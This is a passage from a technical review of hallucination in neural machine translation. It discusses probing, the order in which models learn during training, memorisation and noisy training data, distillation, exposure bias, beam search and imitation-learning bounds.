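On average, accuracy was 15.2 points lower for the hallucinated sentences at the embedding and 16.5 points lower at layer 6. Most of the gap therefore exists before the encoder processes the sentence as a whole. Yan and colleagues conclude that weak embeddings are the main cause of hallucination. This fits the idea of weak evidence, since a word that is rare in the training data gives the network few examples for learning a useful vector.

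Domain shift alone didn't lower the probe's accuracy. On a separate test set of TED talks, accuracy at layer 6 was 43.4% for all sentences, slightly higher than the 41.4% for news. For the hallucinated sentences in the TED set, it was 31.5%. Talks may not be very far from the training text, and Yan and colleagues warn that the two test sets aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the problem is with particular sentences rather than the domain as a whole.

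The decoder results point to cross-attention. At the decoder's fourth layer, accuracy was 35.3% on all the TED sentences and 29.5% on the hallucinated ones. When Yan and colleagues removed cross-attention from that layer, the figures were 20.3% and 20.4%. The gap had closed because the ordinary sentences lost much more than the hallucinated ones, which had presumably been getting less from the source. (At the last layer the gap also disappears, but accuracy there falls to about 5% for both groups, which leaves little room for a difference.)

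All of this evidence is correlational, and it is hard to interpret because of how Yan and colleagues selected the sentences. They used an automatic rule, rather than human readers, to label a translation a hallucination if it had almost no overlap with the reference, measured by a version of BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs. A correct translation can fail this test, especially if it is short, and the IT collections contain many short menu entries and messages. This may be why the rule flagged 43% of the IT sentences but only a quarter of the Koran verses, even though the probe did far worse on the Koran overall.

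The test is also partly circular, because the probe has to predict the words of the same reference that the rule used to select the sentences. If a reference is very free, or belongs to another sentence, neither the model's translation nor the probe's predictions will match it, however good the encoder is. Removing cross-attention would close the gap in that case too, because the source is little help in predicting a reference that doesn't translate it. Some of the 15 points probably reflect weak encoding, but the experiment can't show how many. A causal test would have to repair the embeddings, for example by training only them on new text, and check whether the hallucinations stopped.

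### Fluency comes first in training

If the prior is strong and the evidence weak, this may be partly because of the order in which a model learns them. In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) compared translations from copies of their English–German and English–Russian models saved throughout training.

For about the first 500 training steps, the English–Russian model produced only the ten most frequent target tokens. It then produced frequent pairs and triples of words, followed by longer stock phrases. Words related to the source began to appear among these phrases only later. Voita and colleagues scored the translations with simple language models trained on the target side of the same data. The scores rose far above those of the human references, so the output consisted of unusually common word sequences. During this first stage, the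 source's estimated contribution to each prediction fell.

The source's contribution then rose quickly, and so did translation quality. After 20,000 steps, a quarter of the total, BLEU was already good, and the translations were close to word-by-word. Over the last 40,000 steps BLEU rose by only 0.4, but the model kept learning to put words in an order more natural in the target language. A recurrent model and a decoder-only Transformer went through the same stages.

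The model also learned frequent words much sooner than rare ones, with accuracy on frequent words levelling off early and accuracy on rare words improving more slowly. This could matter a great deal for a medical model translating scripture. "Listen" and "deny" are presumably rare in its training data, so it would have had little opportunity to learn how to translate them, while it would have learned leaflet phrases as well as it could.

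Voita and colleagues observed the order of learning without changing it, so their study can't show that learning fluency first causes hallucination later. They also didn't test whether a model returns to its first stage on unfamiliar text, although the early translations, like hallucinations, consist of common phrases unrelated to the source. They analysed only held-out text from the same collections as the training data, and the fully trained models had already learned to use the source for such text.

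### Training against an overconfident language model

Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, did intervene. They argue that hallucination happens mainly because the model relies too heavily on the prefix, and they tried to correct this in training. They trained a language model alongside the translation model and defined the margin for each correct word as

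margin = p(word | source, prefix) − p(word | prefix)

The margin is similar to the evidence term, but it is a difference between probabilities instead of log probabilities. If the translation model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and the language model gives it 0.2, the margin is 0.7. A margin near zero means that the source has added little to the correct word's probability.

In a sample of 100,000 Chinese–English training pairs, the average margin was 0.33, and 12.45% of the target tokens had a negative margin. Miao and colleagues take the many small and negative margins as a sign of an overconfident language model. This is questionable for the negative margins, because a model that ignored the source completely would make the same predictions as the language model, and its margins would be close to zero. A clearly negative margin suggests that the model did use the source,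 and that doing so made it assign a lower probability to the supposedly correct word.

Their own example fits this reading better, because the fault is in the training pair. The Chinese sentence says that two people are twins but have very different characters. The paired English sentence asks how somebody's mother kept the peace between "these two very different men". More than half of the English tokens have a negative margin, because the Chinese gives even a good translation model no basis for predicting them.

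The second stage of training added a penalty for small margins. A further version also skipped sentence pairs with too many negative margins, on the assumption that the two sentences didn't match. The results below are for Chinese–English news. Three annotators graded the adequacy and fluency of 100 sentences from 1 to 5.

| Training | BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 25.75 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
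| With a language model trained alongside | 25.90 | 4.12 | 4.86 |
| With the margin penalty as well | 26.94 | 4.26 | 4.87 |
| Also skipping suspect pairs | 27.25 | 4.41 | 4.91 |

The penalty raised adequacy by 0.14 and left fluency almost unchanged, as one would expect if the model was using the source better. The average margin rose from 0.33 to 0.44, and BLEU improved for English–German and English–French. Miao and colleagues changed the training and compared the results with suitable baselines, so this is causal evidence that the penalty improves translation.

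The result is weaker evidence about why the penalty helps. The language model stayed fixed in the second stage, so the only way to widen a margin was to give the correct word a higher probability, and ordinary training already aims at that. The penalty changes how much each word counts. When Miao and colleagues removed a factor that gives more weight to words the translation model hasn't yet learned well, BLEU fell to 25.85, which erased the gain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from concentrating on difficult words, whether or not the model had been relying on the prefix for them. They also tested only on standard news test sets, not on text chosen to be unfamiliar, and didn't count hallucinations, so we don't know whether the penalty would have stopped a medical model from writing "drive" after "Do not".

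## Are the wrong outputs sentences remembered from training?

If the prior is strong enough to make the model choose "drive" after "Do not", it might also determine every later word, so that the model writes out a whole sentence from a leaflet. Researchers often call such outputs memorised, but the word is ambiguous. The output may copy a training sentence verbatim, combine stock phrases from the training domain into a new sentence, or only sound like the domain without sharing any long phrase with the training text.

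The medical models' outputs seem to include all of these. The sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters ends with "(see section 5.2)", and European product information for medicines covers pharmacokinetics in section 5.2, so the model may have copied the whole sentence. "There is no experience in the use of ALLAH" can't be a copy, because no medical document would name Allah, but everything before the name is probably a stock phrase. "Do not pass it." may resemble a leaflet only in tone.

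These are guesses. Someone would have to search the training text for the whole output to identify a copy, or for long parts of the output to identify stock phrases. Müller and colleagues and Wang and Sennrich graded outputs for adequacy and fluency, but those grades don't show whether a sentence also occurs in the training text. The evidence on copying comes from other experiments, nearly all of which used familiar text or training data that researchers had deliberately damaged.

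### A score for memorisation

Raunak and colleagues suspected that memorisation lies behind at least some hallucinations. In their sense, a model has memorised a training example if it translates the sentence well only because that example was in its training set. They adapted a score that Feldman and Zhang had developed for classifiers:

memorisation of an example = average output quality of models trained with it − average output quality of models trained without it

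To estimate both averages, they trained ten German–English Transformers, each on a different random sample of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a set of 160,000 taken from TED talks, so a typical example was missing from about four of the ten training sets. They measured quality by comparing the output with the example's reference translation, using chrF (overlap in short character sequences), BLEU or an exact match of the whole sentence.

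One of the most memorised examples is "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the reference "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Including it in training raised the average quality of its translation by 0.94, measured with chrF on a scale where a perfect output scores 1. Average quality must therefore have been at least 0.94 with the example in training and at most 0.06 without it. This is unsurprising, since nothing else in the data would suggest "gobble".

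The score can miss verbatim copying of common training sentences, which matters here. If "Do not drive or use machines" occurs in hundreds of leaflets, leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy scores close to zero even if the model can write the sentence perfectly.

### Adding one word to a memorised sentence

Raunak and colleagues then took the 100 most memorised examples and 100 random others, added each of 30 common words in turn to the front of each source sentence, and checked whether the model hallucinated.

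| Quality measure used in the score | Memorised examples with a hallucination | Random examples with a hallucination | Hallucinations in total: memorised / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 431 / 1 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 180 / 2 |
| Exact match | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 30 / 5 |

With chrF or BLEU, the difference is far too large to be chance. In the 51 cases found with chrF, about eight of the 30 words caused a hallucination on average, so these translations were very fragile. With exact match, the difference is only 8 against 4, which chance could easily produce. It may be smaller because exact match is a crude measure of quality that counts an output with one wrong word the same as an unrelated sentence.

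All 200 sentences came from the training data. The model could translate the memorised ones only because it had seen them, and adding a word turned them into sentences it hadn't seen. This may explain why the translations failed, but not where the new words came from. The test didn't check whether the hallucinated outputs were training sentences.

The memorised examples are also odd sentences, which might be fragile whether or not a model has memorised them. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) provide some evidence against this in *Memorisation Cartography*. For each of five language pairs, they trained 40 models, each on a random half of a million sentence pairs, and calculated a similar score from the probabilities the models gave to the correct words. In English–Dutch, they too inserted words into source sentences. Hallucinations were more common for highly memorised examples when the models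 had trained on those examples, but not when they had trained on other data.

Dankers and colleagues found that memorised examples tend to be the most useful ones in the training set, so removing them wouldn't be a simple remedy. Without them, translation quality fell and hallucinations generally became easier to provoke. The researchers suggest that these examples are less redundant and help the model predict improbable words.

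By contrast, the models hardly memorised badly mismatched pairs. In one such pair, the English is "She's not a child anymore" and the German means that somebody has spoiled the child. Even after 100 passes through the data, models typically gave low probabilities to the targets of these pairs. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce the target of a badly mismatched pair that occurs only once in the training data.

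### Wrong pairs that teach a model to copy

Raunak and colleagues tested what happens when wrong pairs repeat in the training data. They added 21,000 pairs to the 160,000 from TED talks. They took the added sentences from WMT 2014, a larger collection of mostly parliamentary and web text, and matched every source with an unrelated target. They then gave each model either 21 other WMT sentences or the repeated sources, and read the translations. The table gives the number of outputs out of 21, first for German–English and then for English–German.

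| Added pairs | Test sources in training? | Hallucinations | Copies of a training target | Looping outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different wrong target | No | 7 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 wrong targets | No | 9 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 wrong targets | Yes | not reported | 0 / 0 | 16 / 10 |

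A fourth version repeated 21 wrong pairs 1,000 times each. The model reproduced every wrong target when given the corresponding source again.

When many sources shared a wrong target, 38% of the German–English outputs were exact copies of a training sentence, although the model had never seen the sources. For example, the model translated a sentence about how "we" want to avoid an unpleasant situation in future as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". In English–German, just under 10% of outputs were copies. With only 21 test sentences, a gap this large would appear about one time in fifteen even if the true rates were equal, so the direction of translation may not matter.

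The training loss can explain these copies. Each of the 21 shared targets made up about one in 180 training sentences, and the added copies were paired only with WMT sources, so the model could lower its loss by making those targets more probable whenever a source looked like WMT text. BLEU on TED talks fell only slightly, from 33.7 to 33.3 for German–English and from 28.3 to 27.9 for English–German. A developer who tested the model only on talks would probably not notice the fault.

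This resembles the medical model's behaviour, because the fault appears outside the main training domain. But the noisy model had learned wrong translations for WMT text, whereas the medical model had presumably seen no scripture. The model without added pairs is the closer comparison, since it too had trained on only one domain. It didn't hallucinate on any of the 21 WMT sentences, which is weak evidence that a milder change of domain is harmless without bad data. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be about a one in nine chance of seeing no hallucinations in 21 sentences.

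When a source was repeated in training with many different targets, models produced loops instead of copying training sentences. For one such source, the German–English model's output begins "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and soon returns to "has been in the past". Raunak and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise makes the decoder unstable. A simpler explanation is that the model in effect learned to ignore the source and rely on its prior. A source paired with 1,000 random targets doesn't indicate which one to predict, so the model gets the lowest loss by predicting each word from the prefix alone. Its output resembles the strings of common phrases that Voita and colleagues saw early in training.

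Mismatched pairs with no repeated sentences also caused hallucinations, but the outputs weren't copies of training sentences. The model presumably couldn't memorise 21,000 unrelated targets, but it could learn that a WMT source is of little use in predicting its translation. Bad training data can therefore make a model rely less on the source without supplying the sentence it writes.

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the experiment with recordings and transcripts, adding mismatched pairs to 360 hours of audiobooks. When many recordings shared a wrong transcript, most of the hallucinations were copies of the shared transcripts. When every wrong transcript was different, the hallucinations weren't copies, although the model sometimes reused names or terms from the training data. Unlike in the original experiment, loops came mainly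 from identical wrong pairs that occurred repeatedly, not from one recording with many transcripts.

### Copies in an ordinary training set

The planted noise shows that copying can happen, but not how common it is with real data. Guerreiro and colleagues looked for copies among the fully detached hallucinations of their German–English news model. The 118 outputs contained 44 different sentences, and only 4 of these exactly matched a reference in the training data. However, the 44 sentences contained long sequences of words that occur often in training, so recombined stock phrases seem more common than verbatim copies. It would help to know how much of a correct translation also consists of such phrases, because any fluent sentence is likely to share some wording with nearly four million others.

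Raunak and colleagues proposed a way to find copies without searching the training set. Their check flags an output if the model has given it for several different sources and its automatic quality score is among the lowest 1% of translations. In the data from Guerreiro and colleagues, it flagged 47 outputs. These included 7 of the 118 known fully detached hallucinations and 18 correct translations.

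The model often repeated itself despite this low detection rate. The 118 outputs contained only 44 different sentences, so at least 74 duplicated another output. Some may have been translations of identical sources, which the check ignores. The quality filter probably excluded others, because automatic measures can rate a sentence too highly when it is fluent but detached from its source.

Exact copies also appear in much larger systems. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, studied the M2M family, whose main models were trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. For languages with little training data, some hallucinations contained toxic text, and several models wrote the same toxic text for different sources. The researchers found reference translations that exactly matched these hallucinations in the web corpora the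 training data came from. This looks like the planted noise in which many sources share a wrong target, although the researchers didn't establish how many sources each reference had.

### Recalling a translation from part of the source

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, used a test that takes less compute and needs only one model. They cut words from the end of a training source and counted the example as "extractive memorisation" if the model still wrote the complete training target from 75% of the source or less. In an English–German model trained on 48 million pairs, they found this in 520 of 208,242 sampled examples, or 0.25%. The rate was 0.17% for examples that occurred once in training and 0.32% for those that occurred twice.

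One training example pairs the source "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with a German target that translates only "Why study in Peru?" The model gave the same translation after Raunak and Menezes changed "Spanish" to "University", "Short" or "Summer". Across the 520 examples, changing a word in the part of the source that the model didn't need left the output the same in 52% of cases, compared with 17% for a word in the part it did need. A memorised example can therefore make the model mistranslate similar sentences, here by omitting part of the source.

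The same thing happened in commercial systems. In October 2022, Google Translate received a greeting that began "Madam President, Commissioner" and ended with "ladies and doctors", and it produced the German for "ladies and gentlemen". The stock phrase was much more probable after that prefix. Weak encoding is an unlikely explanation, because "doctors" is a common word that the system could surely translate.

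Adding an exclamation mark to the start of the source produced a new translation for 339 of the 520 memorised examples. On an automatic quality measure, the new translations averaged 84.0, compared with 54.6 for the memorised ones. An extra symbol repaired these translations, whereas an extra word had ruined those of memorised TED sentences, probably because the models had memorised different kinds of examples. The TED examples seem to be mostly reasonable translations of unusual sentences, so a model that failed to recall one had little other basis for translating it. The examples in the later study were mostly poor translations of formulaic sentences, which the model could translate properly once it stopped recalling the training target.

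A large language model can recall a translation from its training data even when the source sentence is reworded. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model whose training data included FLORES-200, a set of test sentences translated into about 200 languages. They replaced the source sentences with versions that another language model had translated from Portuguese. Bloomz still scored above 60 BLEU into Tamil for five source languages, including English. Its scores on two other English–Tamil collections were close to zero, so it could hardly translate into Tamil and must have been recalling the FLORES translations.

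Tan and colleagues conclude that Bloomz had mainly memorised the target side. It still scored 20 to 60 BLEU on some sources that shared almost no wording with the originals. Many of the reworded sentences kept the original names, which may have triggered the recall. When the researchers replaced every name, in tests between six widely used languages, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 points. But a model that hadn't trained on FLORES also lost about 10, presumably because the references still contained the old names. In all these tests the source still resembled the one belonging to the recalled sentence, so the results don't show that a completely unfamiliar source will make a model recall an unrelated sentence.

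Whether a source sentence causes a hallucination also depends on the target language. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so in any of the other target languages. If the model had simply failed to understand these sentences, more of them should have caused hallucinations in other languages too.

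### Passing the errors to another model

Developers often train one translation model on the output of another. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's translations. In back-translation, a model translates target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs. Either method could put one model's hallucinations into another's training data.

Raunak and colleagues created both kinds of data with their noisy models. To estimate the number of hallucinations, they took the 1% of outputs least similar in meaning to their source and counted those that looped or occurred for several sources.

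For distillation, the models translated the original TED training sources. The method flagged 41 of the human translations, 120 outputs from a model without added noise, and 688 from the model whose noise had shared wrong targets. It flagged 119 to 136 outputs from each of the other noisy models, about as many as from the model without added noise. Most of the increase over the human translations therefore came from distillation itself or from shared wrong targets. The method also flags some legitimate repetition, since it flagged some of the human translations.

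For back-translation, the models translated a million English sentences into German. The method flagged 7,280 outputs with shared wrong targets and 5,009 with unrepeated wrong pairs, but no more than 12 with the other kinds of noise. The 7,280 figure is probably too low, because the 1% limit allows at most 10,000 outputs, while the check for repeated outputs alone found 176,184. This comparison had no clean model, so some of the repetition may be normal.

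Raunak and colleagues didn't train new models on these translations. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained student models on a teacher model's translations, without deliberately adding noise. Across five translation directions, the students' rate of extractive memorisation was 57% higher than that of same-sized models trained on the original data, even though the teacher's output contained only about 18% of the original targets. Given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student translated the phrase, supplied the missing "Republic" and added the name of a website that came next in the full source.

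The students also looped 31% more often on average, with large differences between translation directions, and gave the same output for at least five sources 14% more often. Both errors were still rare. Loops made up less than 0.1% of the students' translations of the training sources, and repeated outputs made up between 0.6% and 1.7%.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments shows that the medical model was copying when it translated scripture. Raunak and colleagues acknowledge that the link between out-of-domain text and memorised examples still has to be measured. Their insertion test used altered training sentences, and their copies came from wrong sentence pairs they had added to the training data. Dankers and Raunak translated poetry as an example of unfamiliar text, but the errors they counted there were loops. Student models produced more loops than the comparison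 models in three of four directions, and never in more than about 0.2% of their translations.

A link between memorisation and the medical model's wrong outputs is plausible, because leaflets repeat many standard sentences and repetition makes extractive memorisation more likely. But the most memorised examples in the other sense are rare, idiosyncratic sentences, unlike "Do not drive or use machines". If the model copied that sentence, it was probably because the sentence is common.

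Testing whether the wrong outputs are remembered sentences would not take much computing. Researchers could search the whole medical collection for each of the model's hallucinations and for long parts of them. They could then remove the matching sentences, retrain the model and give it the same scripture. If the retrained model translated the scripture correctly, memorizing those sentences had probably prevented a correct translation before. If it produced a different leaflet sentence, the original copy was probably just one of many outputs that a strong medical prior could have produced.

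## How could exposure bias turn one wrong word into an unrelated sentence?

A strong medical prior could make the model choose a wrong word even if everything it had written so far was correct. Exposure bias is meant to explain what happens after that word. For example, the medical model began its translation of "Wir haben ihn gefunden." ("We found him.") with "Do" and went on to write "not pass it.", even though it could still consult the source at every step.

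Wang and Sennrich state their hypothesis in a few lines. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. In training, the model sees only correct prefixes.
2. Correct prefixes are such good clues to the next word that the model learns to rely on them too heavily.
3. An unfamiliar source provides weak evidence, so the model is more likely to get one of the first words wrong.
4. The wrong prefix then outweighs the source. The model continues the sentence it has begun, and each new word makes the prefix worse.

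By definition, teacher forcing uses only correct prefixes, and weak evidence would lead to more wrong words. It is less clear whether the model relies too heavily on its prefix and whether a wrong prefix outweighs the source.

The unfamiliar domain matters here mainly because it causes the early mistake. If the argument is right, the model also relies too heavily on its prefix in familiar medical text, but Wang and Sennrich explain that this does little harm there because the model seldom gets the first words wrong.

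### Unfamiliar prefixes and over-reliance

Researchers often mention exposure bias and error propagation together, as *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) points out. Exposure bias also combines two claims. The first is that the model was not trained to continue prefixes containing its own errors. The second is that it gives any prefix too much weight compared with the source.

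Either claim could be true without the other. A model could weigh source and prefix sensibly in training but never have had to translate "Wir haben ihn gefunden." after the prefix "Do". Given that prefix, it might write a leaflet phrase, but it might also return to translating the source, stop early or produce gibberish. Unfamiliar prefixes should cause more errors, but there is no particular reason for those errors to be fluent sentences about something else.

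Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give an example of the reverse case, in which relying on the prefix does damage even when every prefix is correct. The usual criticism of models that write one token at a time is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%. But this calculation assumes that the model predicts well after a correct prefix. If it does, a separate program might be able to spot errors and go back. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more concerned that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to predict well in the first place.

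They designed a small puzzle to show this. Several paths lead outwards from a central point, and the model receives a list of all the links, the starting point and a goal. It must write out the one path that reaches the goal. Choosing the first point on the path requires looking ahead. After that, each point before the goal has only one link leading outwards, so a model given the correct path so far can find the next point in the list without using the goal. Training rewards this shortcut and leaves little to teach the model how to choose the first point. Both a Transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, failed on new puzzles of the same kind as those in training.

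*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects this failure to exposure bias. Because the model hasn't learned to choose the important early token, it will probably get that token wrong when it writes the answer on its own, and that mistake can lead to further errors.

The puzzle shows that teacher forcing can teach a harmful shortcut, but it only loosely resembles translation. A translator seldom has to work out the end of a sentence before choosing its first word, and the source provides direct evidence for most words. The closest parallel in translation is what Yu and colleagues called explaining away, in which "Do not drive or use" makes "machines" so predictable that the model gains little by learning the German word for it.

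### Why a perfect model would have neither problem

Suppose a network could represent any probability distribution, had unlimited training data, and always reached the lowest possible loss in training. It would learn the true probability of each next word given the source and the prefix. By the chain rule, translations sampled word by word from these probabilities would follow the same distribution as the human translators' own. The network would never write a prefix that no translator would write, so it would have no unfamiliar prefixes to continue. It also couldn't rely too heavily on the prefix, because doing so would raise the loss.

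So teacher forcing is harmless under ideal conditions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about robots that learn from human demonstrations. Plain copying converges on the expert's behaviour if the robot observes everything relevant, has unlimited data covering every kind of situation, and uses a model that can represent that behaviour.

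The medical model doesn't meet these conditions. Even unlimited leaflets would contain no scripture, so the training data would also have to cover the kind of text the model will translate. Exposure bias can therefore do harm only alongside another problem, such as limited data, a limited network or an unfamiliar source.

*Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2021) reports Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling, a remedy for exposure bias. Scheduled sampling trains the model on prefixes that contain its own words but takes the next word from the reference. The prefix and the next word then don't belong to the same distribution, so training might fail to reach the correct model even with unlimited data and capacity. Such a method could help a limited model while making an ideal one worse.

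### How a hallucination can overtake a correct translation

Beam search adds another way for an early mistake to win. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the first word of the correct translation has a probability of 0.30 and each later word has 0.35. The first word of a hallucination has only 0.05, but each later word has 0.40. After n further words, the probabilities of the two partial translations are

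correct: 0.30 × 0.35ⁿ

hallucination: 0.05 × 0.40ⁿ

The correct translation starts six times as probable as the hallucination, and each further word multiplies this ratio by 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. The table also gives the ratio if the later words of the hallucination each have a probability of only 0.30.

| Further words | Lead of the correct translation, later hallucinated words at 0.40 | Lead, later hallucinated words at 0.30 |
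|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 28 |
| 13 | 1.06 | 45 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 131 |

At 0.40, the hallucination overtakes after 14 further words. At 0.30, it never does, because the lead grows with every word. A modest difference in the later probabilities therefore decides whether the early mistake is harmless. (The example assumes two sentences of equal length, since a shorter sentence has fewer probabilities to multiply.)

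The hallucination can overtake the correct translation only if it is still in the beam by then. Greedy decoding drops it at the first word. A beam of 4 keeps it at that point only if its first word is among the four most probable. After the second word, its probability is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. If the correct first word has three continuations with a probability of 0.10 each, besides its best one, each of those three sequences has a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. They and the best continuation, at 0.105, fill the beam and push the hallucination out. A beam of 50 would probably keep it.

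"Do not drive or use machines." is too short to overcome a lead of 6 to 1 at the rates in the example. It has seven tokens after "Do", counting each word, the full stop and the end marker as one token each, and seven tokens can overcome a lead of only about 2.5 to 1. So either the model only slightly preferred a correct opening to "Do", or the later words of the hallucination had a much larger advantage than 0.40 against 0.35.

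The 0.40 does not prove that the model is ignoring the source, because a nearly perfect model might also give those words a high probability. Once the prefix is "Do not drive or use", no continuation can produce a good translation of a verse about people who deny the truth, and "machines" is still the most sensible next word. A good model would heavily penalise the word where the hallucination departs from the source, but might hardly penalise the words after it. Over-reliance on the prefix is easier to recognise when a good translation is still possible. After "Do not", for example, the model could have continued with "listen".

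### The comparison with learning from an expert

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, studied this kind of problem before neural translation existed. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what the expert does in each situation and trains the learner to do the same. But the learner's actions affect which situations come next, so one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never faced. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

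Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's situations, and the task has T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, it would make Tε mistakes on average. But a mistake at any of the T steps might spoil up to T others, which gives an upper limit of T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that resembles teacher forcing. The learner trains to predict the next item in a sequence with the correct previous item as its input. When it has to use its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes is

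T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹] / (4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of 1%, this gives about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps and 6.4 in 40, so doubling the length more than triples the number of mistakes. If mistakes did not affect later steps, there would be 0.2 in 20 steps and 0.4 in 40.

The total loss grows more slowly with length if an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in each situation it reached, and adds these answers to the training data. If each mistake leads to only a limited loss once the expert takes over, the total loss grows in proportion to the length. Using DAgger for translation would require people to continue enormous numbers of faulty prefixes, such as "Do not pass" for a source that means "We found him." Scheduled sampling avoids this work by reusing the existing reference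 translation.

Spencer and colleagues describe a case in which over-reliance and unfamiliar situations reinforce each other. A self-driving car learns from a human driver, who usually brakes for several moments in a row. The previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, so the car learns to depend on it. If the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) attributes such failures to the learner misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree, because the learner observes all the relevant variables in those experiments. They blame limited data or a model that can't represent the expert's behaviour, the same conditions under which teacher forcing can fail.

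They also distinguish between situations that the expert visits rarely and those it never visits. Even rare visits give a learner some information about how to recover, which limits how fast errors grow. If the expert never visits a situation and the model can't fully copy the expert, errors that grow with the square of the length are unavoidable in the worst case, unless the learner can keep consulting the expert. A leaflet opening paired with a line of scripture almost certainly never occurs in the medical training data, so the model would have to generalise from other sentences. These bounds don't predict how well it would do that.

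### How fast do errors accumulate in generated text?

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to language models. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the action, and teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss. Total error should then lie between Tε and T²ε, where ε is now the average loss per token on correct prefixes, relative to an ideal model.

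They tested this with GPT-2, an early language model, which continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages after seeing the first 50 tokens of each. In place of an ideal model, they used a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text. They report that accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, but stayed far below the worst case, which for a text of 100 tokens would be 100 times the minimum of Tε. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than the minimum, beam search 70% more, and one form of random sampling only 25% more. Earlier errors did lead to further ones, but most of the total error would have occurred anyway.

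The experiment is also only indirect evidence about translation. After a mistake, a model that continues a passage has only the opening to help it recover, whereas a translation model has the complete source sentence. Sentences are also much shorter than these passages, which were up to 512 tokens long.

They also found that perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities a model gives to correct next words, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on correct prefixes but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own text. Developers could likewise see a translation model do very well under teacher forcing without learning how it behaves after a mistake.

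### Newer theory puts less blame on teacher forcing

The bound of Ross and Bagnell starts from a given error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how large the errors will be after training on n complete examples with the logarithmic loss, the one that translation models use. Adding up the log probabilities of the words gives the log probability of the whole sentence, so this training fits the distribution of whole sentences. If the true model is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

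D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

where D² measures the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. Doubling the number of examples halves the limit, while making the examples longer has no effect. This requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as a Transformer does. Otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length.

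In the proof for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, errors don't multiply because a sequence counts as wrong once the learner departs from the expert, whatever the learner does afterwards. Until that first departure, the learner and the expert are in the same situations, so practice in the expert's situations is enough to control how often a departure happens.

The result applies most cleanly when one score covers the whole output. If each wrong word is penalized separately and the expert's choices vary, as translators' choices do, the number of examples needed can still grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues found that greater length did no harm in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. It also made little difference in a simplified test of text generation, though those results were less clear-cut.

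Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, remove the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. The errors can then grow with length again. The best available candidate might have a D² of 0.001, while training word by word selects one whose D² is larger by a factor proportional to the length. For 50 words, that would be about 0.05, ignoring constants. In the worst case, no training method that adds up separate losses for each word can avoid this. A method that compares whole sequences can, but it takes too much computing to be practical. (The worst case is an artificial one in which the best candidate is almost perfect and each step has its own parameters.)

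So on familiar text, teacher forcing alone isn't enough to make errors compound; the model must also be too limited. This may partly explain why the medical model hallucinated so rarely on medical text. Neither theorem applies to scripture, because both assume that the source sentences come from the same distribution as in training.

The older account is still common. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that teacher forcing causes cascading hallucinations because it keeps language models from learning to recover from their own mistakes. They cite Foster and colleagues to support the claim that errors grow faster than the length of the output, but the main result of that work is that such growth is often avoidable.

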